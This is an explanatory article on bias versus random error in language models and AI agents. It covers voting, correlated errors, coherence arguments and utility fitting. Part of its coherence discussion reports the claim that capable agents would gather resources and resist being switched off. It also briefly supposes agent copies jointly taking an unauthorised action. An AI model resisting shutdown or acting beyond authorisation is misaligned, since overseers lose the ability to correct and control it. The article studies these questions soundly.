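# Consistent preferences versus random error in language models, and what they mean for AI agents

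## What is the difference between a noisy model and a biased one?

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text how writing tends to continue, and answers questions by producing such continuations. If you ask it the same question twenty times, it may give two or three different answers. When some of these are wrong, the errors may scatter in no particular direction or repeatedly fall on the same side. Statisticians call the scatter variance and the repeated lean bias. Since 2025, researchers have also examined the possibility that a model's many biases are consistent with one another, so that its choices between outcomes fit a single ranking. This matters in practice because companies now run language models as agents, which are systems that use tools to take a series of actions toward a goal, with limited human review of each step. When an agent buys or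 books things, its biases can affect what it orders and pays for. Researchers still disagree about whether a ranking inferred from a model's answers to a questionnaire governs, or even predicts, what the same model does elsewhere.

Suppose a company lets an agent order printer paper from two suppliers, A in Denmark and B in Portugal, that offer the same paper at the same price with the same delivery time. A noisy agent splits its orders about evenly, with no pattern to the sequence. A biased agent sends 55% of its orders to A. An agent with organised preferences favours Danish suppliers for paper, laptops and freight, and still chooses them when they cost slightly more, until the price difference outweighs that preference.

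We can't distinguish these agents using a single order, and it is hard to do so with a short run of orders. An even-handed agent will by chance give A at least 55 out of 100 orders nearly one time in five, but at least 550 out of 1,000 less than one time in a thousand.

### Why the same question gets different answers

Most of the variation between runs is deliberate. A model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software then draws one of them in what *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes as a weighted random choice. A setting called temperature controls the draw. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable token, at least in theory. At temperature one, it draws using the probabilities the model computed. If the model gives "A" a probability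 of 0.55 and "B" 0.45, the agent buys from A on 55% of runs at temperature one and on all of them at temperature zero, although the model's preference is the same. Making the same choice on every run is therefore poor evidence of a strong preference. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, repeats a warning that lowering the temperature may reduce the visible variance only by adding bias to the estimate.

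Some variation remains even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes giving a large open model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and getting 80 different texts. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". The variation came from the server, which processes many users' requests together. The size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers, and because computers round as they add, a different order can give a slightly different sum. When the engineers fixed the order of addition, all 1,000 texts were identical. Such small differences can change only a choice that was already close, such as one between two equally good suppliers. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and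 translation, likewise attributes the remaining variation to the few items where a model scores two options almost equally.

The form of a question can also change while its meaning stays the same. A company may write "choose a supplier" one day and "which vendor should we use?" the next, and its software may list A above B or B above A. Such changes add noise if they occur at random, but if one wording favors A and the company uses it on every order, the effect is a bias. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study of how AI systems fail, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) count variation both between repeated answers and from changes to the prompt. On their multiple-choice tests, they hold the model fixed, draw at least 30 answers to each question, and randomly change the worked examples that precede it.

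### Bias needs a neutral answer

Noise is variation between a model's answers to the same question that has no consistent direction, and bias is a departure from the intended or neutral answer that recurs in the same direction. Bias exists only relative to a target, as Hägele and colleagues note. For the printer paper, the target is an even split, because A and B don't differ in any way that matters to the company. In other cases, the buyer may want the model to lean one way. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) tested how 17 models chose between competing products. When the products had equal ratings, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick favoured the cheaper one by 93 percentage points, a highly systematic preference that few shoppers would object to.

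Where no natural target exists, researchers have to construct one. *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (2026) compares how often a model picks a country as the more uncooperative one with how often an unbiased baseline would, across eight functions of the UN Security Council. Every model in the study picked China more often than the baseline in six of the eight functions. Some models picked France more often than the baseline, while others picked it less often. The reliability of such results depends on how well the baseline is constructed.

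A biased agent is usually noisy as well. If an agent sends 55% of its orders to A, any one order is nearly as hard to predict as a coin flip, and the bias shows only over many orders.

Position bias, the tendency to pick an option because of where it appears in the question, shows that a bias can be systematic without reflecting values. In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026), models recommended one of two closely matched products to a customer. OpenAI's GPT-4o chose the first-listed product in 56.3% of 14,976 trials, and in about 65% where the descriptions gave it little basis for choosing. The much smaller Llama-3.1-8B did so in about 97%. An agent with this bias might have to choose between two printer paper suppliers, A and B. If the purchasing software always lists A first, the agent appears to favour A. If the software alternates the order, purchases divide evenly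 and the agent appears indifferent. As Buecheler and colleagues point out, an agent that always takes the first option scores exactly 50% on a balanced test. Both impressions are misleading because the agent is choosing by list position, whereas a value, as ordinarily understood, concerns what one gets. Swapping the order reverses the agent's choice even though the suppliers, the paper and the price stay the same.

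The position a model favours is also rather arbitrary. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) showed shopping agents eight products in two rows of four. GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the leftmost column, Claude Sonnet 4 the two middle ones, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the right-hand side. When Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's favoured row switched from the bottom to the top.

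### Isolated leanings and organised preferences

An agent may have many biases of this disconnected kind. It might send 55% of its paper orders to A, favour laptops with a "best-seller" badge, and book freight with whichever firm is listed first. Each bias is real and will recur, but knowing one doesn't help predict the others. Organised preferences, by contrast, fit together into one ranking of outcomes.

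The agent's preference for Danish suppliers fits a simple formula. With the usual price of every good set at 100, each offer scores minus its price, plus 4 if the supplier is Danish. A Danish offer at 103 scores −99 and beats a Portuguese offer at 100, which scores −100, but a Danish offer at 105 scores −101 and loses. The preference is organised because the same 4 points correctly predict the agent's choices for laptops and freight as well as for paper. Someone who had seen only the paper orders could predict the price at which the agent would drop a Danish haulier.

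Real systems show parts of this pattern. In *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*, Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026) asked three models from early 2025 for recommendations on subjects from running shoes to universities. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash named American entities more often than European ones in all eight topics where the researchers could assign a home region. They also tended to name American entities more often than Asian ones, but there were exceptions, including smartphones, where GPT-4o favored Asian entities. The lean toward American entities is therefore broad, but the study asked for recommendations without attaching prices to the options, so it cannot show how much quality or money the models would have given up for an American brand. It is also not obvious what a neutral answer would be, though the researchers did check some topics against outside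 figures. The top ten of one world university ranking held five European institutions and four American ones, while the models' own top tens were mostly American.

*Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for the other half, the trade-off. The researchers let 12 agents search the web for products, hotels and scholarly papers, and compared items from different websites that met the same requirements and had the same position in the results. Every agent favoured some sites and avoided others. The researchers then looked at pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement and the agent selected exactly one of the two. Agents chose the worse item 68% of the time (the median across models and domains) when it came from a favoured site and the better one came from an avoided site, and 2% of the time when the sites were reversed. These biases are strong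 enough to override quality, but they look piecemeal. All 12 models favoured Walmart while only two favoured Target, another general retailer, and nothing in the results links favouring Walmart to favouring Booking.com.

How often an agent picks a product is also a weak guide to how much extra it will pay for it. Buecheler and colleagues raised the price of one of two matched headphones until GPT-4o chose it only half the time. At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the headphones marked "Only a few left in stock" 95% of the time, but a premium of 1.6% was enough to bring that down to half. It chose headphones marked "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" over a rival marked "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" only 72% of the time, but it took a premium of 22.3% to bring that down to half. Someone who knew only that an agent sends 55% of its orders to A could not tell whether B would need to offer a discount of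 one cent or twenty euros to win them back.

### Preferences, rankings and utility functions

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) brought decision theory's exact terms for preferences to the centre of the debate about language models. A preference, written x ≻ y, means that an agent ranks outcome x above outcome y, as when it buys from a Danish firm although a Portuguese one offers the same terms. Because models answer with some randomness, the paper records the probability that a model picks x over y, presenting the options in both orders and pooling the results. Shares of 55% and 95% for x both indicate a preference for x, but the second indicates a stronger one.

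An agent's preferences are complete if, for any two outcomes, it either ranks one above the other or is indifferent between them. An agent that ranks Danish suppliers above Portuguese ones but has no settled attitude, not even indifference, between Danish and Polish ones has incomplete preferences. Preferences are transitive if x ≻ y and y ≻ z always imply x ≻ z. For its preferences to be transitive, an agent that ranks Danish above Portuguese and Portuguese above Polish must rank Danish above Polish. If it ranks Polish above Danish instead, the three choices form a preference cycle. A cycle needs at least three options, so comparing only the two paper suppliers could never reveal one. An agent that settled each of the three pairs by tossing a coin would produce a cycle in two of the eight possible patterns, or 25% of the time, so a low rate of cycles has to be judged against that figure.

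A utility function assigns a number to each outcome such that U(x) > U(y) exactly when x ≻ y. If Danish ≻ Portuguese ≻ Polish, for example, the function could assign them 3, 2 and 1. For a finite set of outcomes, such a function always exists if preferences are complete and transitive. It can't exist if preferences form a cycle, because some number would have to be larger than itself. The numbers 300, 2 and 1 would work equally well, because the definition uses only their order. The strength of a preference therefore has to be inferred from other information, such as prices or the frequency of choices.

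A stated preference is the answer a model gives when asked what it prefers and nothing depends on the answer. For example, an agent answers on a questionnaire that a supplier's nationality is irrelevant. A revealed preference is what the model's choices imply when it must carry them out or live with them. For example, the same agent orders 55% of its paper from Denmark. Mazeika and colleagues rely mainly on stated preferences.

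A utility function primarily describes choices, and it can include influences that nobody would call values. Allouah and colleagues fitted one formula to their agents' purchases in which price, ratings, badges and position on the page all contribute to a product's utility. The fitted coefficients imply that moving a product from the bottom row to the top offset roughly a doubling of its price for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1. This accurately describes what the agents bought, but it would be odd to conclude that they value the top row itself. Buecheler and colleagues similarly decline to call the premiums they measured willingness to pay. Across twelve truthful rewrites of one product description, GPT-4o's premium for the same claims ranged from 2.3% to 8.0%.

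Testing whether a utility function causes the choices it describes requires an intervention. Song and colleagues intervened on the website names. When they hid the sites' names and addresses, the agents' preferences for particular sites weakened. The agents also selected the same item more often under a favoured site's label than under an avoided site's label. The label itself therefore affects the choice, but the reason is less clear. Supplying information that was missing from the listings reduced the effect, which suggests that the agents were partly using the site as a clue to quality. An agent could likewise favour Danish paper because it believes the paper is good, without any attachment to Denmark.

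There are two competing views of the leanings of language models. The older view is that they are haphazard residues of the training data, because the model has absorbed many unrelated opinions and repeats different ones at different times. Mazeika and colleagues argue that the leanings form a value system, because the larger the model, the better its choices fit a single utility function. *Utility Engineering and EnigmaEval*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, where most of those researchers work, contrasts reflections of bias in the training data with structured systems of value.

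A consistent ranking of countries fits both views. Text from the internet may well describe some countries more warmly than others whatever the subject, and a model that merely absorbed this would rank countries consistently too. Consistency is therefore evidence against random choice, but it doesn't show where the preference came from. The two views differ more in what they predict. If the agent's preference for Danish paper belongs to a value system, it should reappear at about the same strength when the agent hires a haulier or shortlists software firms. If the preference is left over from the training text, it has to be measured separately for each new task.

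## Why does consistent bias matter more when a model acts as an agent?

The harm done by an agent's preference for Danish paper depends on what happens after each choice, wherever the preference comes from. A person who asks a chatbot to recommend a supplier can overrule a poor recommendation before spending anything. An agent places the order itself, and may place thousands before anyone looks at the pattern. Over that many orders, random errors often cancel out, while consistent ones add up. The usual safeguards, such as asking the model several times or having a second model check the first, also work better against noise than against bias. But this argument depends on conditions that some of the work companies give to agents doesn't meet.

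### Errors that add up

An agent with no preference between suppliers A and B gives A an average of 500 orders out of 1,000, with a standard deviation (a typical distance from that average) of about 16. An agent that sends 55% of its orders to A gives it 50 extra. Over 10,000 orders, the standard deviation is 50 and the bias adds 500 orders. In general, after n orders, the standard deviation is 0.5√n and the bias adds 0.05n. Both equal 5 at 100 orders, and beyond that the bias's effect is larger by a growing margin.

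A small bias can therefore outweigh much larger random errors. Suppose one agent overpays or underpays each invoice by €10 at random, and another overpays every invoice by €1. After 10,000 invoices, the first agent's errors will typically leave the company about €1,000 up or down, while the second agent's will cost it €10,000.

The random errors cancel only in the total. Hägele and colleagues use the standard decomposition of squared error into squared bias plus variance. For a single decision, the two parts count equally. Averaging n independent decisions divides the variance by n but leaves the squared bias unchanged. This helps a company that cares about its yearly paper bill, but not a hospital whose agent schedules patients, because seeing one patient too early doesn't make up for seeing another too late.

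The errors also have to be independent, and an agent with a memory can break this condition. For example, an agent might pick supplier A at random on its first day and write "usual supplier: A" in its notes. If it then follows its notes, that one random choice becomes a bias that lasts as long as the notes do. Rerunning the agent from scratch would show that the choice was arbitrary, but the company's orders would look the same as if the agent had a lasting preference for A.

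### Why voting doesn't remove bias

Engineers often reduce noise by running a model several times on the same question and taking the most common answer, a method called self-consistency or majority voting. Voting favors the answer the model is most likely to give, whether or not it is correct. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one 60% of the time. A majority of 25 independent runs is then right about 85% of the time. But if the model gives the right answer only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 15% of the time.

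*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that when there are more than two possible answers, voting can pick the right one even if the model gives it only 30% of the time, provided the wrong answers are scattered. If seven wrong answers each come up 10% of the time, the right one gets seven or eight of 25 votes on average, and each wrong one gets two or three. If a single wrong answer comes up 45% of the time, it will usually win the vote. The guide cites a test on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in which voting over 40 runs raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%.

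Voting gives less favourable results on harder questions. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, ran two small models 64 times on each of 198 graduate-level science questions. Voting raised average accuracy slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama-3-8B, but it lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. The average still rose because the gains on a few questions were large, up to 70 percentage points, and the losses on many others were small. If a model gets a four-option question right in 20% of runs, some wrong answer must be more common, so a large enough vote will almost always be wrong.

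In Bahuguna's data, an operator could not reliably spot such cases by how strongly the runs agreed. Where runs agreed most, the most common answer was right only 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama. The model's confidence in a single run was no better a guide to which runs to trust on a given question. Even when a Qwen run ended in a minority answer, the model typically rated the letter it chose hundreds of millions of times more probable than the next most likely letter. Both models are small and the questions are hard, so these rates won't carry over to the strongest systems.

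Larger models also settle on wrong answers. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, examined repeated runs of GPT-4.1 on the same science questions. They calculated that, in three of four sets of runs, a vote would go wrong at most 0.6% of the time if the model had the same chance of being right on every question and scattered its errors evenly. The actual share of wrong votes was between 42% and 60%. Assuming instead that the model has a fixed leaning on each question and draws its answers independently around it reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement observed in the votes that went wrong. A separate bias on each question is therefore enough to explain most of the agreement, although the calculation can't show where those biases come from. On open-ended competition mathematics, the same assumption reproduced only 59% to 78%.

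Models that reason at length before answering make fewer mistakes, but the mistakes they do make are more alike. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that this similarity hurts voting wherever the vote depends on diverse answers, but that reasoning also shrinks the set of problems where this matters by a factor of 2.7. The net effect was too small for the study to measure. The study also tested seven ways of giving more weight to confident answers, across eight models and five benchmarks, and none beat a plain majority vote.

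In the purchasing example, voting strengthens the agent's bias toward A. If the agent chooses A in 55% of single runs, a majority vote of 25 runs will choose A about 69% of the time, and a vote of 1,001 runs will choose it more than 99% of the time. The agent is then steadier, but it almost never buys from B. Hägele and colleagues also find in their tests that combining several attempts reduces the share of error that comes from variance. The errors that remain are mostly the recurring ones. To find them, the company needs a check that doesn't depend on the model's most common answer, such as comparing its choices with prices and delivery records.

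### Many copies of one model

When ten companies hire ten human buyers, the buyers' prejudices differ and partly offset one another. If the companies all use the same language model, every copy has the same learned parameters. Random errors still differ between copies, but a preference for Danish suppliers appears at all ten companies, so a Portuguese supplier can't make up at one company what it loses at another.

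Even a weak correlation between errors limits how much averaging can reduce them. If the errors of every two copies have a correlation of ρ, averaging n copies reduces error only as much as averaging n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent copies. For 100 copies with a correlation of 0.1, that is about nine independent copies.

Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company had more similar errors, and so did more accurate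 models, even when they came from different companies.

This weakens the common safeguard of having one model check another's work. In the same study, models used as judges gave too much credit to models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. A company that has a second model review its purchasing agent would miss a bias toward Danish suppliers if the reviewer shares that bias.

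Kim and colleagues also simulated a labour market in which each firm interviews the quarter of applicants that its model ranks highest. If 20 firms ranked people at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a model picked at random from the study's 20, about 20% got none. If every firm used the same ranking for the same job, the figure would be 75%. Some of these applicants may be rightly excluded, since competent recruiters would also agree that certain people don't fit the job. But when a shared bias puts an applicant in the bottom three quarters, there is no employer with different errors who might interview them. As *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) recounts, Kleinberg and Raghavan used a formal model in 2021 to show that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisy, independent evaluators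 would.

High agreement between models is easy to misread, though. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two models will agree more than chance predicts if both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones, even if nothing else connects them. Kim and colleagues partly avoid this problem by counting only cases where both models are wrong, but a question with one especially tempting wrong answer would still raise their figure. The problem is more serious for *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions. Each error is the forecast probability minus the outcome (0 or 1). The outcome is the same for all three models, so their errors would be correlated even if their biases were unrelated, because every sensible forecast is too low when something unlikely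 happens.

Similar mistakes on exams and forecasts also don't prove that models have similar preferences. Neither does joint misbehaviour by copies that can communicate. If hundreds of copies of an agent exchanged messages while taking part in the same unauthorised action, they might have followed one another.

### Searching with a slightly wrong measure

An agent often has an advantage over a human buyer because it can compare hundreds of offers. But the longer the list, the more a small bias can decide the result. If the agent that gives every Danish offer 4 extra points chooses between one Danish and one Portuguese offer, with prices falling at random between 90 and 110, it buys Danish 68% of the time. With five offers from each country, it does so 86% of the time. With 50 from each, it does so more than 99.9% of the time, because a list that long nearly always includes a Danish offer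 within 4 points of the cheapest Portuguese one.

With 100 offers, the agent pays on average only about 0.2 points more than the lowest price available, so the buyer loses little and auditors checking the spending would find almost nothing wrong. But the Portuguese suppliers lose nearly every order.

A buyer has more to lose when the agent misjudges quality. Suppose an agent chooses among 100 equally good products, and its estimates of their quality contain errors with a standard deviation of one point. The product with the highest estimate will be overrated by about 2.5 points on average, compared with about 1.5 points if there are only ten products. The agent picks the product it overrates most, because only the errors make the estimates differ.

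Both random and consistent errors can cause this overrating, but random errors are easier to correct. If the error is random, a fresh estimate of the winning product won't be inflated on average. If it comes from a bias toward certain phrases in product descriptions, the second estimate will repeat it. Sellers can also learn which phrases work and add them to their listings, whereas an error that changes direction from one run to the next has no such pattern for them to learn.

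Searching with an imperfect measure is usually still better than not searching. If the agent's errors vary as much as the products' real quality, about half of the winner's apparent lead is real, and a longer list yields a better product on average. The problem is serious when the highest-scoring options are no longer the good ones, for example because sellers have worked on their descriptions and neglected the product.

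### When noise does more damage

Random errors don't cancel out when a task requires every step to succeed. An agent that completes each step correctly 99% of the time will complete 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time. An agent with a mild preference for one supplier might still complete all 100 steps successfully. For a company that needs a shipment to clear customs, the agent that makes random errors is clearly worse.

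How much this matters depends on whether the agent notices its mistakes. If it can detect a failed step and try once more, with the same 99% chance of success, the probability of completing all 100 steps rises to about 99%. The second attempt helps because the first failure was random. A model that consistently misreads a certain customs form will misread it again. Retrying also works only if the first attempt did no lasting harm, and an agent can't take back a bank transfer or restore a deleted database that has no backup.

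When an agent's actions can't be undone, random error can cost more than consistent bias. An agent that overpays by €1 on each of 10,000 orders costs the company €10,000. A second agent has no preference between suppliers, but on each order it has a one in 10,000 chance of sending €1 million to the wrong account. Over 10,000 orders, its expected cost is €1 million, and the chance of at least one such error is 63%. The second agent's errors may be random in direction, but their costs don't cancel out, because no opposite error brings the company an extra €1 million.

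Hägele and colleagues compare failures dominated by variance to industrial accidents, and failures dominated by bias to the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. They expect the accidents to make up a larger share of the risk as AI systems take on harder tasks. This distinction describes the pattern of failures, but an operator also has to know how much harm each one does. Bias is the greater concern when an agent makes many small, reversible choices, but noise is at least as serious when every step in a long task must succeed or when the agent can take irreversible actions.

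### Do capable agents have to be coherent?

A few unrelated biases would be enough to cause most of the problems above. There is a separate argument that capable agents will end up with organised preferences, because agents without them lose money needlessly. The classic illustration is the money pump.

Suppose an agent prefers a Danish contract to a Portuguese one, a Portuguese to a Polish one, and a Polish to a Danish one, and will pay €1 to exchange a contract for one it prefers. It starts with the Polish contract. A broker offers to exchange it for the Portuguese contract for €1, then that for the Danish contract for another €1, and finally that for the Polish contract for a third €1. The agent accepts every time because it prefers each new contract to the one it holds. It ends up with the contract it started with and €3 less. A broker who repeated this cycle 1,000 times would collect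 €3,000.

Decision theorists would call the agent's strategy dominated, because keeping the Polish contract would have left it better off in one respect and no worse off in any other. The money pump works only if the broker knows the agent's preferences and the agent doesn't look ahead or notice that it has traded in a circle.

The step from avoiding such losses to having a utility function relies on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern about choices between lotteries, such as a 90% chance of delivery on Monday and a 10% chance of no delivery. An agent's choices can be represented as maximising expected utility, the average utility of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities, if and only if its preferences satisfy four conditions. The first two are completeness and transitivity. The third, independence, requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in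 the same proportion, doesn't reverse the preference between them. The fourth, continuity, requires, roughly, that a small enough chance of a much better or much worse outcome doesn't reverse a preference.

Coherence arguments combine the theorem with money pumps. The argument is that an agent that violates the theorem's conditions risks a sure loss, and a sufficiently capable agent won't accept sure losses, so it will maximise expected utility. People who make this argument often add that such an agent would pursue goals, gather resources and resist being switched off.

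In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, Rohin Shah objects that every possible behaviour maximises some utility function. For any agent, we can define a function that assigns 1 to whatever action the agent would take after a given history of events, and 0 to every other action. The agent maximises this function perfectly, even if it is a robot that twitches at random or the victim of the money pump. We therefore cannot infer whether an agent will gather resources or pursue goals just from knowing that it maximises some utility function.

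Shah's construction works because it allows a separate number for every possible history. The formula for the Danish suppliers uses only prices and a single bonus of 4 points, so it would be wrong if the agent turned down a Danish haulier who charged 2 points more than a Portuguese one. A utility function fitted to some of a model's choices can also fail to predict others, so successful predictions would be informative. Shah's objection shows that the theorem alone doesn't guarantee this success, so it has to be established by observation.

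Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts that coherence rules out no behaviour but argues that it can still make some behaviour more likely. In her example, an assistant buys a gym membership for $5 a week, pays $2 more for a version with morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evening. It now pays $6 for roughly what it could have had for $5. Although an observer could always invent a utility function that favours this exact sequence, an assistant that is actually trying to save its user money has a reason to correct itself. Its developers also have a reason to correct it, and competitors that waste less have an advantage over it.

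The second of these pressures is the easiest to imagine for today's language models. A developer who rewards an agent for the money left at the end of a task will penalise a strategy that pays €3 to go in a circle. It is unclear how strong this pressure is. Grace notes that people still have incoherent preferences after hundreds of thousands of years, and that the argument may not apply to a system that has nothing inside it corresponding to preferences.

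In *There are no coherence theorems*, Elliott Thornley (writing as EJT) disputes an earlier step in the argument. He says no theorem shows that agents must maximise expected utility or else risk pursuing dominated strategies. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't involve losses. The complete class theorem, which proponents also cite, does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. Money pump arguments also rest on assumptions, and Thornley thinks the ones used to argue for completeness are false.

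An agent with incomplete preferences has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, which can be distinguished from indifference by offering a small discount. If an agent is indifferent between a Danish contract and a Polish one, it will prefer whichever is discounted by €1. With a preferential gap, it may still prefer neither, just as someone torn between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album might remain torn if the egg came with an extra dollar.

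Such a gap could expose the agent to another kind of pump. Suppose the agent holds a Danish contract at €100 and has a gap between a Polish contract and the Danish one at either €100 or €101. It might swap the €100 Danish contract for the Polish one, then swap that for the Danish contract at €101, ending up €1 worse off than if it had done nothing. But its preferences never compel it to make either swap. Thornley proposes a policy to prevent this loss, under which the agent never chooses anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After giving up the Danish contract at €100, it refuses the same contract at €101. Thornley argues that this policy never requires the agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive and it knows in advance which trades are coming.

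A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *There are no coherence theorems* objects that Thornley needs a stronger case against completeness and against other arguments that an incoherent agent can lose money. The policy also has practical drawbacks. The agent has to remember what it has turned down, which is difficult when a long task outgrows its working memory or when several copies handle different steps. And once it has given up the Danish contract, it acts as though it prefers the Polish contract to the Danish one at €101, so for the rest of that task its choices may look like those of an agent with complete preferences.

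Thornley's policy doesn't help the agent with circular preferences, because that agent strictly prefers each new contract to the one it holds. It has a reason to change its preferences, while an agent with gaps in its preferences can keep them and lose nothing. Avoiding losses therefore gives agents some reason to become more consistent, but not to rank every pair of outcomes. Finding out how complete and transitive a particular language model's preferences are requires measurement.

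### What coherence adds to the risk

Organised preferences matter because they make separate biases add up. Suppose an agent buys 100 kinds of goods, places 1,000 orders for each, and leans 55% toward one country for each kind. If the direction of the lean varies at random between goods, the biases largely cancel, and the country that comes out ahead typically gains around 500 of the 100,000 orders. If every lean favours Denmark, Danish suppliers gain 5,000. Consistency across tasks increases the total effect, just as consistency across orders does within a single task.

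A coherent agent also wastes less effort undoing its own work. Grace compares an incoherent agent to a company that cycles through three chief executives with different priorities, each reversing some of the others' work. An agent with one set of preferences puts all its resources toward the same goals, which increases its effect whether those goals are useful or harmful.

Coherence doesn't determine which aim an agent has, how strongly it holds that aim, or whether it plans ahead. The agent with a 4-point preference for Danish suppliers is coherent, but it abandons them once they cost 5 points more. An incoherent agent with access to the company's bank account could do far more harm than this one.

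Organised preferences are also easier to correct, provided they hold across tasks. A company that has measured the 4-point bonus in its paper orders could add 4 points to the quoted price of every Danish offer before the agent sees it, which would make the comparison fair for laptops and freight too. With 100 unrelated biases, it would need 100 separate measurements. But if the company wrongly assumes that the bonus is the same everywhere, the correction will create a bias against Danish suppliers wherever the agent had none.

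## How is a utility function fitted to a model's choices, and how well does it fit?

Researchers measure how well a model's preferences fit one ranking by asking it to choose between many pairs of outcomes. They assign each outcome a number so that the numbers reproduce the choices as closely as possible, then check whether the numbers also predict choices left out of the fitting. Mazeika and colleagues used this method on 23 language models, and several later studies copy it. The numbers predict the stronger models' choices far better than chance, so those choices can't be pure noise. But a model with only a fairly crude sense of good and bad would do about as well on the main test.

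### Asking for the choices

The researchers used 500 outcomes, each a short sentence such as "You receive a kayak", "Global poverty rates decline by 10%" or "An asteroid impacts Earth causing global devastation". In each question, the model sees two outcomes, labeled Option A and Option B, and is told to answer only "A" or "B" to show which state of the world it would prefer. This is a forced choice because the model can't answer that it has no preference. The model answers each question ten times in one order and ten times with the options reversed, at temperature one. If it picks the kayak in 16 of the 20 answers, the researchers record an 80% preference for the kayak. A model that always answers "A" ends up at 50%, so the researchers don't mistake this habit for a preference.

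There are 124,750 possible pairs of 500 outcomes, and asking about each pair 20 times would take about 2.5 million answers per model. Mazeika and colleagues used 8,965 pairs, about 7% of the total. They began with a random set in which each outcome appeared in two pairs, and fitted provisional utilities. They then added pairs in batches of up to 500, favouring pairs whose outcomes had close utilities and had so far appeared in few comparisons. Comparing outcomes with very different utilities reveals little about either, because the model's choice is easy to predict.

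The held-out pairs used to test the fit are a random sample, so many of them compare something plainly good with something plainly bad, such as $500,000 with the asteroid. This makes them easier on average than the pairs used for fitting.

The main text reports 18 open models, whose parameters anyone can download, and 5 proprietary ones: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 2. The appendix lists 28 open models, so it is unclear exactly how many models each result covers. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

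### Turning choices into utilities

A utility function in the strict sense can't describe a model that picks x on some runs and y on others, because U(x) is either larger than U(y) or it isn't. A random utility model solves this by giving each option an average value plus random variation. Mazeika and colleagues use the Thurstonian model, which the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed in 1927. It treats the utility of an outcome o as a random draw from a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve:

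U(o) ~ N(μ(o), σ²(o))

The mean, μ(o), is the outcome's average utility. The variance, σ²(o), describes how much that utility changes from one answer to the next. For every question, the Thurstonian model draws a utility for x and another for y, independently, and picks the option with the higher draw. The difference between two such draws also follows a normal distribution, with mean μ(x) − μ(y) and variance σ²(x) + σ²(y). The probability of choosing x is therefore

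P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, so Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is 84% and Φ(2) is 98%. A preference gets stronger as the two means move apart and weaker as the variances grow. Fitting adjusts the 500 means and 500 variances to bring the predicted probabilities as close as possible to the observed ones.

The main alternative is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each outcome a single number r and uses a different curve, the logistic function:

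P(x ≻ y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x) − r(y)))

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), a paper on training language models from preference data, points out that the Bradley-Terry model, like any utility function, can't represent a preference cycle. The Thurstonian model can't either, because it favours x over y exactly when μ(x) is larger than μ(y). This restriction makes the fit informative, since both models would fit a chooser with truly cyclic preferences badly.

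The two models differ mainly in that the Thurstonian model can give each outcome its own variance. Suppose a language model's answers about "You receive a horse" vary widely between runs, so that it sometimes chooses the horse over much better outcomes and sometimes chooses much worse outcomes over the horse. The Thurstonian model can describe this by giving the horse a large variance, whereas the Bradley-Terry model has only r to adjust. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), a study of transferring beliefs between versions of a model, uses a Thurstonian model without this flexibility, setting every variance to 1 and fitting only the means.

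### A perfect ranking can produce cycles

Suppose the purchasing agent's utility for a Danish contract has a mean of 1, for a Portuguese one 0, and for a Polish one −0.5, each with a variance of 0.5. Any two variances add up to 1, so the formula reduces to Φ of the difference between the means. The agent chooses Danish over Portuguese 84% of the time, Portuguese over Polish 69% of the time, and Danish over Polish 93% of the time. (A Bradley-Terry model scaled to match the 84% would give 70% and 92% for the other two, so with equal variances it makes little difference which model one uses.)

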